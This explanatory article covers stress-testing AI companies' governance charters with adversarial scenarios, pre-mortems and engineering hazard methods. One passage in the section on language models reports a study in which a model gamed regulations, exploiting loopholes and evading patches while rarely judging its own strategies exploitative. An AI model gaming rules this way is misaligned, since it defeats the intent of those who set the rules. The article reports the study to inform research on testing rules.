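# Testing AI Governance Proposals with Adversarial Scenarios Before They Are Adopted

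## How AI developers are governed and how such structures fail

Adversarial scenario questioning tests a governance proposal before anyone adopts it. The testers take a draft charter, suppose that something hostile or unlucky has happened, and trace what the rules allow each actor to do next. A charter here means any text that sets out who holds power in an organisation, such as a company's certificate of incorporation, its bylaws, a trust agreement, a constitution or a treaty. Delegates to constitutional conventions argued this way long before the practice had a name, and lawyers, military planners and internet administrators have since built more formal versions. The method is relevant to artificial intelligence because some of the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), have unusual charters. Their founders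 wanted some check on commercial pressure, so they wrote one into the rules about who appoints and dismisses whom.

### The legal forms

In an ordinary corporation, the stockholders elect a board of directors, and the board hires, oversees and can dismiss the chief executive. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's announcement of its departure from this model, explains that directors are tied to stockholders because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, and because companies often pay them in stock. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the law also binds directors to stockholders. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P*, a ruling of the state's Court of Chancery, Cook (2026) restated the rule that directors of a conventional corporation must aim at long-term value for stockholders. They may consider other people's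 interests only as a means to that end.

Anthropic bases its case for a different governance structure on externalities, the costs and benefits that a business creates for people who never contracted with it. The general public can't bargain with a business as customers and suppliers can, and Anthropic expects AI's effects on the public to be very large while the law is still catching up. A board that answers only to stockholders has little reason to hold back a profitable model that endangers outsiders.

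The mildest remedy is to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter also requires them to weigh the interests of anyone the company's conduct materially affects. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the difference with the sale of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty to stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed considerations other than price.

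Enforcement is weak, though. A director's balancing decision stands if it is informed and disinterested and if some person of sound judgment could approve it. Members of the public can't sue over it, because directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. Stockholders can sue if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The threshold is therefore much lower for a very large company once it is listed. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, at which fewer than 29,000 shares would be enough.

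Stockholders who get into court can still lose. In the case Cook decided, two lenders to MPower, a public benefit corporation that finances international students, had offered it urgent funding on terms that would raise their holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Stockholders who together owned more than half the company objected and asked for a vote, but never got one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal, and Cook dismissed the suit because the statute protected the committee's decision.

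Public benefit status changes what directors may weigh but leaves stockholders in charge of appointing them. Under a controlling nonprofit, a charity, which has no stockholders, appoints the company's directors instead. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the best-known example. The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, when the restructuring of October 2025 closed, but special rights let it appoint every director and replace any of them at any time. How much this restrains the company depends partly on whether the two boards contain different people. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called them virtually identical at the time, although OpenAI planned for two of the Foundation's directors to give up voting seats on the company's board within a year. It also depends on whether the Foundation alone holds these powers. Delaware's attorney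 general announced that the nonprofit alone could appoint and remove directors, while the campaign group Not For Private Gain describes its right to fire them as non-exclusive, which would mean that somebody else holds that right too.

A purpose trust achieves a similar result in a different way. In a normal trust, trustees look after property for beneficiaries, who can take them to court. A purpose trust has an aim instead of beneficiaries. Delaware's statute, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, allows any declared purpose that is possible to attain, charitable or not. Because there are no beneficiaries to hold the trustees to account, the trust's terms can name an "enforcer", and a court can appoint one if they don't. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the company's directors, is a purpose trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023),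 who drafted the trust as the company's outside counsel, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees choose their own successors, and that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of stockholders can enforce the trust. The power to take the trustees to court therefore lies largely with parties whose interests the trustees must balance against the public's.

Supervoting shares keep power with founders by carrying ten or even twenty votes each, where an ordinary share carries one (Fortune, 2026). If founders hold all the ten-vote shares and everyone else holds ordinary shares, the founders have a majority of the votes once they own just over 9% of the company. With twenty votes per share, 5% is enough. Companies say the arrangement lets founders pursue a longer-term vision, while critics say it makes them less accountable. It has also become common. *Anthropic’s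 dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. In an AI company, such shares can hold off investors who want faster returns, but only for as long as the founders want to resist commercial pressure.

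Developers combine these forms because each leaves a gap. Public benefit status lets directors put safety ahead of profit, and a trust or nonprofit that can dismiss them gives them a reason to do so. Founder shares keep new investors from outvoting everyone else. The structure Anthropic set out for its stock market listing combines all three. Its trust elects most of the board, and a single share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. But each added body also creates seats that can fall vacant and votes that can tie.

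### Succession failure, capture and deadlock

A succession failure occurs when a post falls vacant, or passes to someone the designers would not have trusted, and the rules are inadequate for the situation. For example, a founder might control the board through one special share, under a charter with no provision for the founder's death. When the founder dies, the share passes by will to a nephew who wants to sell it to the highest bidder.

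Capture happens when a person or group gains control of the body meant to restrain them. Suppose a safety committee can halt any product release, and the chief executive nominates its members. After four years, all five members are the chief executive's former colleagues, and the committee has stopped objecting to anything.

Deadlock occurs when a governing body cannot make a decision it is responsible for because of a tie, a veto, vacant seats or the lack of a quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid vote). It usually favours whoever prefers the default outcome. For example, if a six-member board needs four votes to delay a launch and splits three to three, the launch goes ahead on the planned date.

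One failure can also lead to another. Suppose a trust appoints three of a company's five directors and management holds the other two seats. One of the trust's directors resigns, and the trustees can't agree on a replacement. The board now splits two to two on every contested question. Under the bylaws, the chair, who is also the chief executive, breaks ties, so the vacancy has given one person control of the company even though everyone followed the rules.

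Before Anthropic's listing, an empty board seat made it possible for the chief executive alone to decide a split vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post from October 2026, examines the certificate of incorporation then in force. The trust could fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of those four had been empty since a resignation in May. Four trust directors could outvote the other three, but three could at best tie, and the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. The post gives no example of a vote decided this way. Still, the possibility had existed for months, and loops found it just by reading the certificate and asking what would follow from the vacancy.

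### What the questioning consists of

To test the founders' share in Anthropic's listing, one could ask what happens if the founders fall out or leave. According to Lichtenberg, if most of them can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow the split among public stockholders. The share lapses once the number of founders remaining in the founders' company, out of the original seven, has stayed below three for 90 days. A persistent tester would also ask whether one or two remaining founders could cast 50.1% of the vote during those 90 days. That depends on how the founders' agreement counts a majority, so the tester would want to read that agreement too.

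Adversarial testing assumes that the founders have fallen out and examines what would follow under the proposal's text. Unlike forecasting, it does not require an estimate of how likely the quarrel is, so it is useful even when nobody can make a sensible one. Drafters must consider the likelihood later, when they decide whether a repair is worth its drawbacks.

Researchers who probe AI models for dangerous behaviour call the practice red teaming, and Anthropic used the same phrase for outside lawyers' scrutiny of its trust. The resemblance is limited because a tester can run a model thousands of times and observe what it does, while someone testing a charter can only interpret its text and guess how people would behave under it. A court might interpret the text differently.

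Reviews after a failure have better evidence than scenario tests, because the event happened and investigators can interview those involved. But they come too late for the organisation that failed, and they cover only the one sequence of events that occurred.

### Why the time before adoption matters

Once a charter is in force, the people it gives power to often have a say in whether it changes. The smallest number of members who can prevent a decision is called the blocking minority. If a decision needs *k* votes out of *n*, the blocking minority is *n* − *k* + 1. If a board of seven needs five votes to amend its bylaws, three directors can stop any amendment, including one that would remove an advantage of their own.

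Tully (2026), in *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*, describes an extreme version in which only holders of SpaceX's supervoting shares can remove Musk as chief executive, as chair or from the board. Musk controls those votes, so he cannot be removed without his consent. At MPower, the two lenders obtained similar control by contract. They secured seven board seats and a term requiring both lenders' written consent before the company changes its corporate documents.

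Anthropic's trust is hard to amend partly by design, because investors could otherwise easily vote the safeguard away. Anthropic described making the trust resistant to "end runs" as one of the hardest design problems, and acknowledged that designers rarely get such a thing right the first time. Its solution, Morley and colleagues report, lets a supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, but the required supermajority grows over time. Mistakes therefore become harder to correct the longer they go unnoticed. Anthropic wrote an earlier version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021, and because the trust would not elect a director until 2023, the company spent the interval looking for weaknesses and revising the legal design.

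A charter can still be changed after it takes effect. OpenAI replaced its structure in 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. If drafters find a flaw before adoption, they only need to rewrite the clause and persuade the people who have yet to sign.

### Four outcomes, and the trouble with hindsight

A test of a charter can end in several ways. The testers may find a flaw and the drafters may fix it. The drafters may instead leave the flaw in because the repair costs too much, offends someone whose signature they need, or seems out of proportion to the danger. The testers may also miss a flaw, or raise a false alarm about something that another clause or the general law already deals with.

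Finding flaws in a governance proposal should be credited separately from fixing them, because objections protect no one if the text stays the same, and a fix can create a new flaw. For example, giving the chief executive a casting vote resolves deadlocks, but it also lets them control the company when a board seat is vacant. False alarms do harm too, since each added precaution makes the charter longer and gives someone another veto. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a precaution was needed. If a clause on vacancies is never used, it may have deterred people who would have exploited a vacancy, or there may have been nothing to deter.

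Another difficulty is that missed flaws look obvious afterwards. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some were also told which outcome had supposedly occurred, and they rated that outcome as more likely than people who weren't told. The bias remained even when people were asked to answer as though they didn't know the outcome.

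The experiment in Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) is closer to a drafter's situation. Participants judged whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify further precautions. A majority of those who reviewed matching evidence after a flood found the decision not to take them negligent.

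OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023, and most of them then lost their own seats. Anyone who now reads the rules that governed these events already knows the outcome. The fairest defence against hindsight is to rely on dated records. A failure counts as foreseen if someone described it in writing before it happened, closely enough to name the event and the rule that would handle it badly. A general worry about the abuse of power doesn't qualify. If nobody wrote anything down, the test is whether people who had the draft but didn't know the outcome would have picked out this danger from the others they could imagine. Warnings that never came true should also be counted, because a critic who predicts a hundred disasters will probably have predicted the one that occurred.

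## Turning a draft charter into test scenarios

When loops examined Anthropic's certificate, a board seat was already empty. People testing a draft charter have no such event to prompt them, because the body it describes doesn't exist yet. They have to invent the resignations, disputes, delays and unwanted successors themselves. Without a routine for this, they will mostly test whatever they were already worried about.

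In an invented draft charter, a company that develops AI models sets up a six-seat safety committee. Each new model needs at least four of the committee's votes before the company can release it. The chief executive nominates the members, and the board of directors appoints them for three years. The company's own staff write the safety reports that the committee reads.

### Listing the powers and disturbing them

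Testers start by listing every power in the draft and who holds it. For each power, they note who can start the decision, who has to agree, who can stop it and by what date. They also note what happens if nobody acts, which is easy to forget. In the example, a model without approval stays unreleased, so an idle committee blocks every release. If the draft let a release go ahead unless the committee objected within 30 days, an idle committee would allow every release. The list should also include powers from outside the charter, such as the consent rights that MPower's lenders secured by contract, and minor powers, such as setting an agenda or writing a report.

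Next to each holder, the testers write down who appoints them, who can remove them and who chooses a replacement. Drawing these relationships as arrows makes circles easy to see. In this draft, the chief executive nominates the committee that can halt the chief executive's own releases. The list also shows that the draft sets no deadline for the chief executive's nominations.

The testers then change one thing and leave everything else as the drafters imagined it. Six changes cover a lot of ground:

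- Remove a person. A committee member dies or resigns. Who has to fill the seat, and what can the others do in the meantime?
- Install a hostile successor. The next chief executive regards the committee as an obstacle. Which powers would such a person use first?
- Split the vote. The committee divides three to three on a release.
- Delay a decision. The chief executive nominates nobody, or the committee keeps asking for one more test.
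- Withhold information. Staff leave a bad result out of the safety report. Can the committee demand the raw data?
- Let a party ignore a ruling. The committee refuses a release and the company goes ahead anyway. Who can take the company to court, and how quickly?

Reviewers of bills and treaties can use the same changes. *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, an essay prompted by California's AI bill SB 1047, recommends playing a motivated adversary to test AI laws, as testers do with AI models.

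For each scenario, the testers trace what the charter permits each person to do next and note the clause that permits it. They continue until someone has made a decision or nobody can act. They must not fill gaps with common sense. If the draft has no rule about a long vacancy, the record should show a missing rule, even if everyone is sure the board would resolve it.

The general law fills some gaps in a charter and can change the effect of a clause that looks harmless, so a lawyer should check the trace. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) describes the Australian constitution's 1901 ban on dual citizens in parliament. In 2017 people realised how the ban interacted with other countries' citizenship laws. The discovery unseated the deputy prime minister and threatened the government's majority. Nobody could have worked out from the constitution alone which members were ineligible.

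The verdict can be short. It records whether the rules lead to a tolerable result, lead to a bad one, contradict each other, or fail to cover the scenario. It should cite the clauses and be dated to guard against hindsight. A fixed form makes verdicts easier to compare. One useful example is the template that ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, used for its 37 stress tests.

The drafters then amend the text or write down why they won't, and the testers run the scenarios again. They should include the ones the old draft passed, because a clause written for one scenario can change the result of another. Software developers rerun old tests after fixing a bug for the same reason. There is also a reason to keep testing after adoption. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that regulated companies reorganise themselves around a new rule, so it is better to treat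 a policy as a hypothesis to simulate and revise.

### Six seats and four votes

Removing members one by one from the invented committee shows how much a fixed threshold depends on full membership. A release needs four votes, so when *s* members are sitting, *s* − 3 of them can block it. With all six members, blocking a release takes three people. After one resignation it takes two, and after a second it takes one. After a third, only three members remain, and even a unanimous committee can't approve a release.

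When two colleagues leave, a lone sceptic who lost every vote at full strength gains a veto, even though nobody has changed their mind. The sceptic then has a reason to hope that the seats stay empty. A company that can't release any product will look for a way around the committee, and directors under that much pressure may abolish it. The deadlock may therefore be unsafe, even though some people might accept it because no dangerous model gets out.

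The drafters could instead require votes from more than half of the sitting members. At full strength, that is still four.

| Sitting members | Votes needed (fixed at four) | Members who can block | Votes needed (more than half of those sitting) | Members who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | approval impossible | 2 | 2 |
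| 2 | 4 | approval impossible | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | approval impossible | 1 | 1 |

With this amendment, vacancies alone no longer paralyse the committee as long as it has at least one member, but they now make it easier for the chief executive to control. Suppose four of the six members doubt the chief executive's judgement and two are loyal. The terms of three doubters end in the same spring, and the chief executive nominates nobody. Three members remain, and the two loyal ones have enough votes to approve a release. Under the fixed threshold, the chief executive would have gained nothing from this, because approval required four votes. Testers who reran only the vacancy scenario would miss this problem, because the amended charter passes that test.

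A third draft might keep the new threshold but require at least three votes in favour. The two loyal members then can't approve a release on their own, and the remaining doubter has a veto. With only two members left, nothing can pass, so deadlock returns after four vacancies instead of three. To prevent that, the drafters might let a retired judge fill any seat that has been empty for 60 days. The judge then holds a power, so the testers have to add the judge to the list and ask what happens if the judge dies, delays or is a friend of the chief executive.

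No quorum threshold fully solves the problem of empty seats. If the few remaining members can make decisions when most seats are empty, whoever can keep seats empty gains influence. If they can't, whoever prefers the default outcome benefits. Drafters can choose which of these failures to accept, and they can make long vacancies less likely.

The word "sitting" needs its own test. If three of six members have conflicts of interest and may not vote, all six are still sitting, so a release still requires four votes but only three members can vote. Counting only the members present would solve this, but it would also let a faction win by calling a meeting when its opponents are away.

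### What engineers' methods add

The six disturbances still leave much to the testers' imagination. Engineers who design chemical plants and aircraft have a similar problem and have developed more systematic ways to generate failure scenarios.

One of them is the hazard and operability study, which engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s. A team goes through a plant's design section by section and combines each quantity, such as flow or temperature, with a fixed set of guide words. "No" and "flow" together prompt the team to ask what could stop the flow in this pipe, what would follow and what protects against it. The same words work on a decision:

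| Guide word | Coolant in a pipe | The committee's approval of a release |
|---|---|---|
| No | No coolant flows | The committee never votes |
| More | Too much flows | The committee starts to rule on hiring and pricing |
| Less | Too little flows | Members approve after reading only a summary |
| Part of | The coolant lacks an ingredient | The company uses the approval and drops its conditions |
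| Reverse | Coolant flows backwards | The committee withdraws an approval after release |
| Other than | Another liquid flows | Somebody else approves in the committee's name |
| Late | Coolant arrives after overheating | The committee votes after the release |

"Reverse" is useful here because it exposes a gap that none of the six disturbances would obviously have revealed. The invented charter has no clause on withdrawing an approval, so if the committee learns of a danger a week after a release, it may no longer have any power to act.

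In failure mode and effects analysis, which dates from the American military of the late 1940s, engineers list each component, the ways it can fail and the effects of each failure. They often score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores. In a charter, the components are posts and clauses, and the detection score is the most useful addition, because everyone notices a vacancy, whereas a captured committee keeps meeting and approving things as before. A tester might give a vacancy 5 for severity, 6 for frequency and 1 for difficulty of detection, which makes 30, and give capture 9, 3 and 9, which makes 243. These products look more precise than they are, because nobody keeps failure rates for safety committees as manufacturers do for pumps, and the frequency scores are therefore little more than guesses.

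System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, suits organisations better. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. In an example from *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a municipality uses an algorithm to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits, and the loss might be a wrongful denial. The analysts then draw the control structure, a hierarchy of organisations, instruments and processes, and identify the hazards and the constraints that would prevent them. For each control action, they ask whether harm could follow if somebody failed to take it, took it in the wrong circumstances, took it too early or too late, or stopped too soon. Finally, they work out how each of these failures could happen, which gives them "loss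 scenarios". *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes using such scenarios to check the coverage of safety cases, the structured arguments that developers make for a system's safety.

The drawing has to show feedback as well as commands, and this is probably STPA's main benefit for a charter. In the example, the committee controls releases but gets its information from staff who work for the chief executive. If the report left out one result, the committee could approve a dangerous model even though it followed the voting rules. A tester who looked only at appointments and votes would miss this.

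Failure rates and the assumption that failures are independent don't work well for rules made for people. Unlike machine parts, people can cause failures on purpose. Those who want a release will read the charter to find the easiest way to get one, and they may arrange several "failures" together. People can also repair a bad situation by talking to each other, and an engineering diagram of the charter won't show this.

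### Testing two disturbances together

Suppose a charter creates ten posts and bodies. Applying six disturbances to each gives 60 scenarios, which would take one tester 30 hours at half an hour each. The scenarios can be combined into 60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 pairs, which would take one person about 22 working weeks at the same rate. There are 34,220 combinations of three.

Testing the pairs still matters, because the chief executive's route to capture in the second draft depended on both the departures and the refusal to nominate. Testing either one alone would not have revealed it.

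Software engineers reduce this kind of work by packing many pairs into each test, but the method doesn't transfer well to charters. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can cover all four combinations of every pair. A charter scenario in which five people have resigned, two are lying and a court has been ignored is very hard to trace, and one disturbance can hide the effect of another.

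Testers can choose pairs more productively by looking at the reasons behind the single-disturbance verdicts. If a verdict reads "adequate, because the board can dismiss the chief executive", the second disturbance should be a board that can't or won't do so. If each of the 60 verdicts relies on two safeguards, this produces 120 pairs instead of all 1,770 possible pairs. Testers should then add pairs with a common cause. A serious quarrel rarely makes only one person resign, and a chief executive who withholds nominations may also withhold information. Testers can safely leave out pairs that affect unrelated decisions, such as an ill treasurer and a late safety report.

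### Two methods from 2026

In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) ran a similar test on 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia, on subjects that included AI, assessment, privacy, appeals and procurement. Poudyal fixed the collection, the scenarios and the scoring rules on 20 July 2026, before judging any case, which made them harder to adjust once results came in.

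The 15 scenarios form five families of three. Within each family, the activity stays similar while the AI system becomes more independent. In the first scenario, it assists a person who stays in control. In the second, it carries out a task that someone has delegated and will review. In the third, it has standing authority or acts across several settings with little review. In one family, for example, a student gets help with drafting, then has the AI produce an assignment, and finally leaves it to complete a semester's work.

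Poudyal tested the documents of five universities against 15 scenarios, making 75 cases, and scored each case from 0 to 3 on six questions. Do the documents recognise the situation? Does somebody have the authority to decide, with criteria to decide by? Are the documents consistent with each other? Can an affected person follow the procedure? Do the documents protect the rights at stake? Do they provide for their own revision? Poudyal didn't add the scores together, because good privacy rules can't make up for having nobody entitled to decide. A case counts as governed if the documents prescribe an answer, or if they leave it to a named authority with criteria, a procedure and a route for review. If any critical element is missing, the case is "indeterminate".

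Only 20 of the 75 cases were governed, six by a prescribed answer and 14 by structured discretion. The number fell as the AI system became more independent, from 16 of 25 cases to four and then to none. No documents directly contradicted each other. The most common failure, in 50 cases, concerned authority. In all 50, the documents named a responsible role but lacked criteria or a process for that person to use. A charter clause under which a committee "oversees safety" could easily have the same defect, and a tester who checked only that every duty had an owner would miss it.

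The universities did best on assessment, where they already had rules about generated work and staff to apply them. Four of the five had an answer for assignments delegated to an AI. Yet two of the five failed the mildest assessment scenario, in which an AI helps with drafting, so at least one university had clearer rules for an AI that produces the assignment. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that a text that handles a severe case will also handle a mild one.

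Poudyal alone wrote the scenarios, scored every case and audited the scores, so nobody knows how far a second reader would agree. Unpublished procedures might also fill some of the gaps. The method is further limited as a test of charters because it measures whether documents lead to an accountable decision, and its escalation steps vary what the AI does but not whether officials act in good faith. A charter with clear criteria and a compliant appeals panel could do well even if the wrong person held power. Poudyal recommends repeating the test after each change of policy or system, to see whether the point of failure has moved and whether a new safeguard has created a dead end.

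Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, sets out a model of "strategic red teaming" for boards that are about to approve a major AI project. It tests the assumptions behind the decision and has six components:

- Mission-alignment testing compares the strategy with the reasons for using AI, to see whether the technology serves the organisation's mission or has started to drive it.
- Assumption mapping turns business cases, forecasts and vendors' claims into a register of assumptions, each with a condition that would show it to be false.
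- Dependency stress testing supposes that suppliers fail, singly or together, and looks for gaps in the evidence that the organisation could recover.
- Economic-fragility testing puts pressure on the projected costs and benefits, and works out the break-even point and what the organisation could no longer reverse.
- Regulatory-exposure simulation checks whether the organisation knows its legal duties and whether each has an owner, evidence and a deadline.
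- Accountability-boundary testing traces who can explain, override, approve or remedy a decision, and lists the responsibilities that nobody holds.

The testers grade the evidence for each assumption as documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted or unknown. A grade of "unknown" counts as a finding, and it also covers evidence that somebody refused to hand over. This grading would be useful for charters, which depend on many assumptions about behaviour. For instance, the invented committee works only if its members read the safety reports. That assumption is graded as asserted until someone checks how members of similar committees behave.

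Janssen also requires an independent committee of the board to commission the work, and bars the executive behind the strategy from narrowing its scope. Managers may correct factual errors but may not soften the findings, and the testers must have no financial interest in the project going ahead. Afterwards, the board records its decision, the weak assumptions it accepted and the events that would trigger a new review.

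Janssen acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the model across organisations, and proposes several ways to do so. Reviewers could grade the same assumptions separately and compare results, boards could consider a strategy with and without the red team's material, and an organisation could try the method on a live decision. Testers could also apply it to past failures, but they would have to guard against hindsight. So only Poudyal's method has been tried on real documents, and those were university policies, which rarely have to withstand a determined attempt to take control.

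### Language models as readers

Language models could make many more tests practical, because a model can trace 1,770 pairs through a charter without fatigue. The traces are useful only if they reveal real gaps without so many false ones that the real ones are hard to find.

Most published measurements used models that are now out of date. Sadler and Sherburn had lawyers hide serious flaws in existing legislation, and the best of six models from mid-2025 found about a tenth of them. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents*, points out that the models had no tools or internet access and that the test had only nine puzzles. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, planted errors in commercial contracts. The most sensitive of their four models flagged nearly every flawed contract, but more than half of its alarms were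 false. In Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme's *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), models often missed flaws instead, accepting tax strategies that the researchers had altered so that they couldn't work.

Later results are stronger. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real regulations, removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and trained a model to get the best outcome under the old rules. The model rediscovered well over half of the loopholes without being told to look for them. In *AIs Hacking the Law*, Schneier (November 2026) described a German report in which researchers used language models to find a substantial number of previously unrecorded flaws in German law. The researchers gave examples but no success rate, so it is unclear how many suggestions they had to discard.

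The experiment by Liu and colleagues also shows how amending and retesting can fall short. After each successful exploit, they added a rule to close it. Many of these rules addressed the visible symptom but not the underlying mechanism, and the model then found subtler versions that complied with the new wording. When asked to judge its own strategies, the model identified only a minority as exploitative. Liu and colleagues conclude that experts must check any loophole a model proposes.

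Voting rules can be tested more reliably by translating them into logic and having a program try every case. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, recalls that Microsoft used such a program, called a model checker, to catch faulty device drivers before they shipped. Tax researchers have had some success with similar methods. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), an older model, GPT-4o, found an inconsistency in the American tax code under only one of three prompts, while formal rules detected it more dependably. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) used simulation on formalised rules to expose a loophole, and identified translating law into rules as the main bottleneck.

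The invented committee is small enough to avoid most of that difficulty. If each of its six seats is vacant, loyal or doubtful, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible committees, and a short program can check them all for cases in which two loyal members could approve a release. This check would have found the flaw in the second draft immediately. Clauses that depend on words such as "reasonable" or "good faith" can't be broken down into a list of cases, so a lawyer still has to judge how a court would interpret them.

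## Pre-mortems and assigned dissent

People who worked on a draft charter often suspect flaws in it but keep quiet about them. A junior lawyer, for example, might notice that the founders can leave committee seats empty and prefer not to tell them. A pre-mortem can bring out such doubts. The organiser tells a group that its plan has already failed, and the members write down why. A program that checks every case can also find flaws that nobody suspected.

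### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem and described it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). After a briefing on the plan, the leader announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally hold back as impolitic. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. The project manager then reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

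In a pre-mortem on the invented safety committee, the leader might announce that three years have passed and the company has released a dangerous model with the committee's approval. One participant might write that staff left a bad result out of the safety report, and another that three committee seats were empty at the time. Because participants work backwards from a bad ending, they can also name causes that the proposal's text doesn't mention, such as members who never read the reports.

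In *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), EFCOG, an association of contractors at American nuclear sites, recommends up to 20 minutes of complete silence, because in ordinary brainstorming the loudest people lead and the rest follow. It also suggests inviting "wild cards", experienced people with no direct connection to the project. The group works out responses together only after it has written up every risk.

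One reason a pre-mortem might work better than asking for criticism is that people think of more explanations for an outcome when they treat it as certain. If they take a failure as given, they look for its causes instead of arguing about whether it would happen. Fischhoff's experiment on hindsight showed how easily a known outcome comes to seem likely, and a pre-mortem deliberately uses a similar tendency.

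The other explanation is that dissent becomes safe. According to McKinsey Quarterly, the start of a project is usually its most harmonious time, when raising problems can seem disloyal. People often hold back even if the leader asks for honest criticism. But once the leader has declared the plan a failure, they are expected to find fault with it. McDermott (2023), who attended one of Klein's sessions as a new graduate, recalled feeling pressure to say something insightful to belong in the room.

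Klein gives an example from a project to supply software to military planners. One team member, who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting, pointed out in the pre-mortem that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers had already built a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The exercise got people to speak up about a flaw and a fix they already knew about.

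### The misquoted 30%

Klein supports the method with a single experiment, which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. He says it found that imagining that an event has already occurred improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that this misstates the result. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so the experiment doesn't support the word "correctly".

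The 1989 result doesn't show whether the extra reasons are as good as the others or only speculation, and the difference matters a great deal for a charter. Suppose a reviewer would ordinarily list ten ways for a draft to fail, four of them real flaws, but lists 13 when told to assume the draft has failed. If the extra reasons are as good as the others, the reviewer has found about five real flaws. If they are all speculation, there are still only four, and the drafters have nine false alarms to deal with instead of six.

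Other writers have repeated the mistake and sometimes made it worse. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) repeats both the 30% figure and the word "correctly", and EFCOG describes an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. The Alliance for Decision Education's website gives the figure as "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes", which is a different claim. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) are more careful in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, saying only that people find it easier to think of plausible reasons for an event if they imagine it has already occurred.

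### What the experiments measured

Collins calls the academic literature on pre-mortems thin, and much of it measures confidence. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 students in five conditions assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered the students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

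Lowering people's confidence in a plan helps only if they were overconfident, and a pre-mortem might also make them doubt a sound charter. It is also a concern that the students regained confidence after writing solutions that nobody had tested. Drafters could be just as reassured by a new clause that makes things worse, like the quorum rule that fixed deadlock in the invented committee but created a way to capture it.

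*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, reports a similar fall in confidence among 53 students with a plan for responding to a university security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had succeeded stayed more confident. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no detectable difference between doing the pre-mortem alone and doing it in a group, although a sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect.

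*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports a much larger project, comprising three experiments and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Pre-mortems reduced overconfidence, but they also led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. People who did a pre-mortem took no more action to improve their results than anyone else. Charter drafters with the same bias would list a hostile investor or an eccentric judge and overlook flaws in their own clauses. They might do better than these participants, who worked alone on personal goals, because colleagues can point out those flaws.

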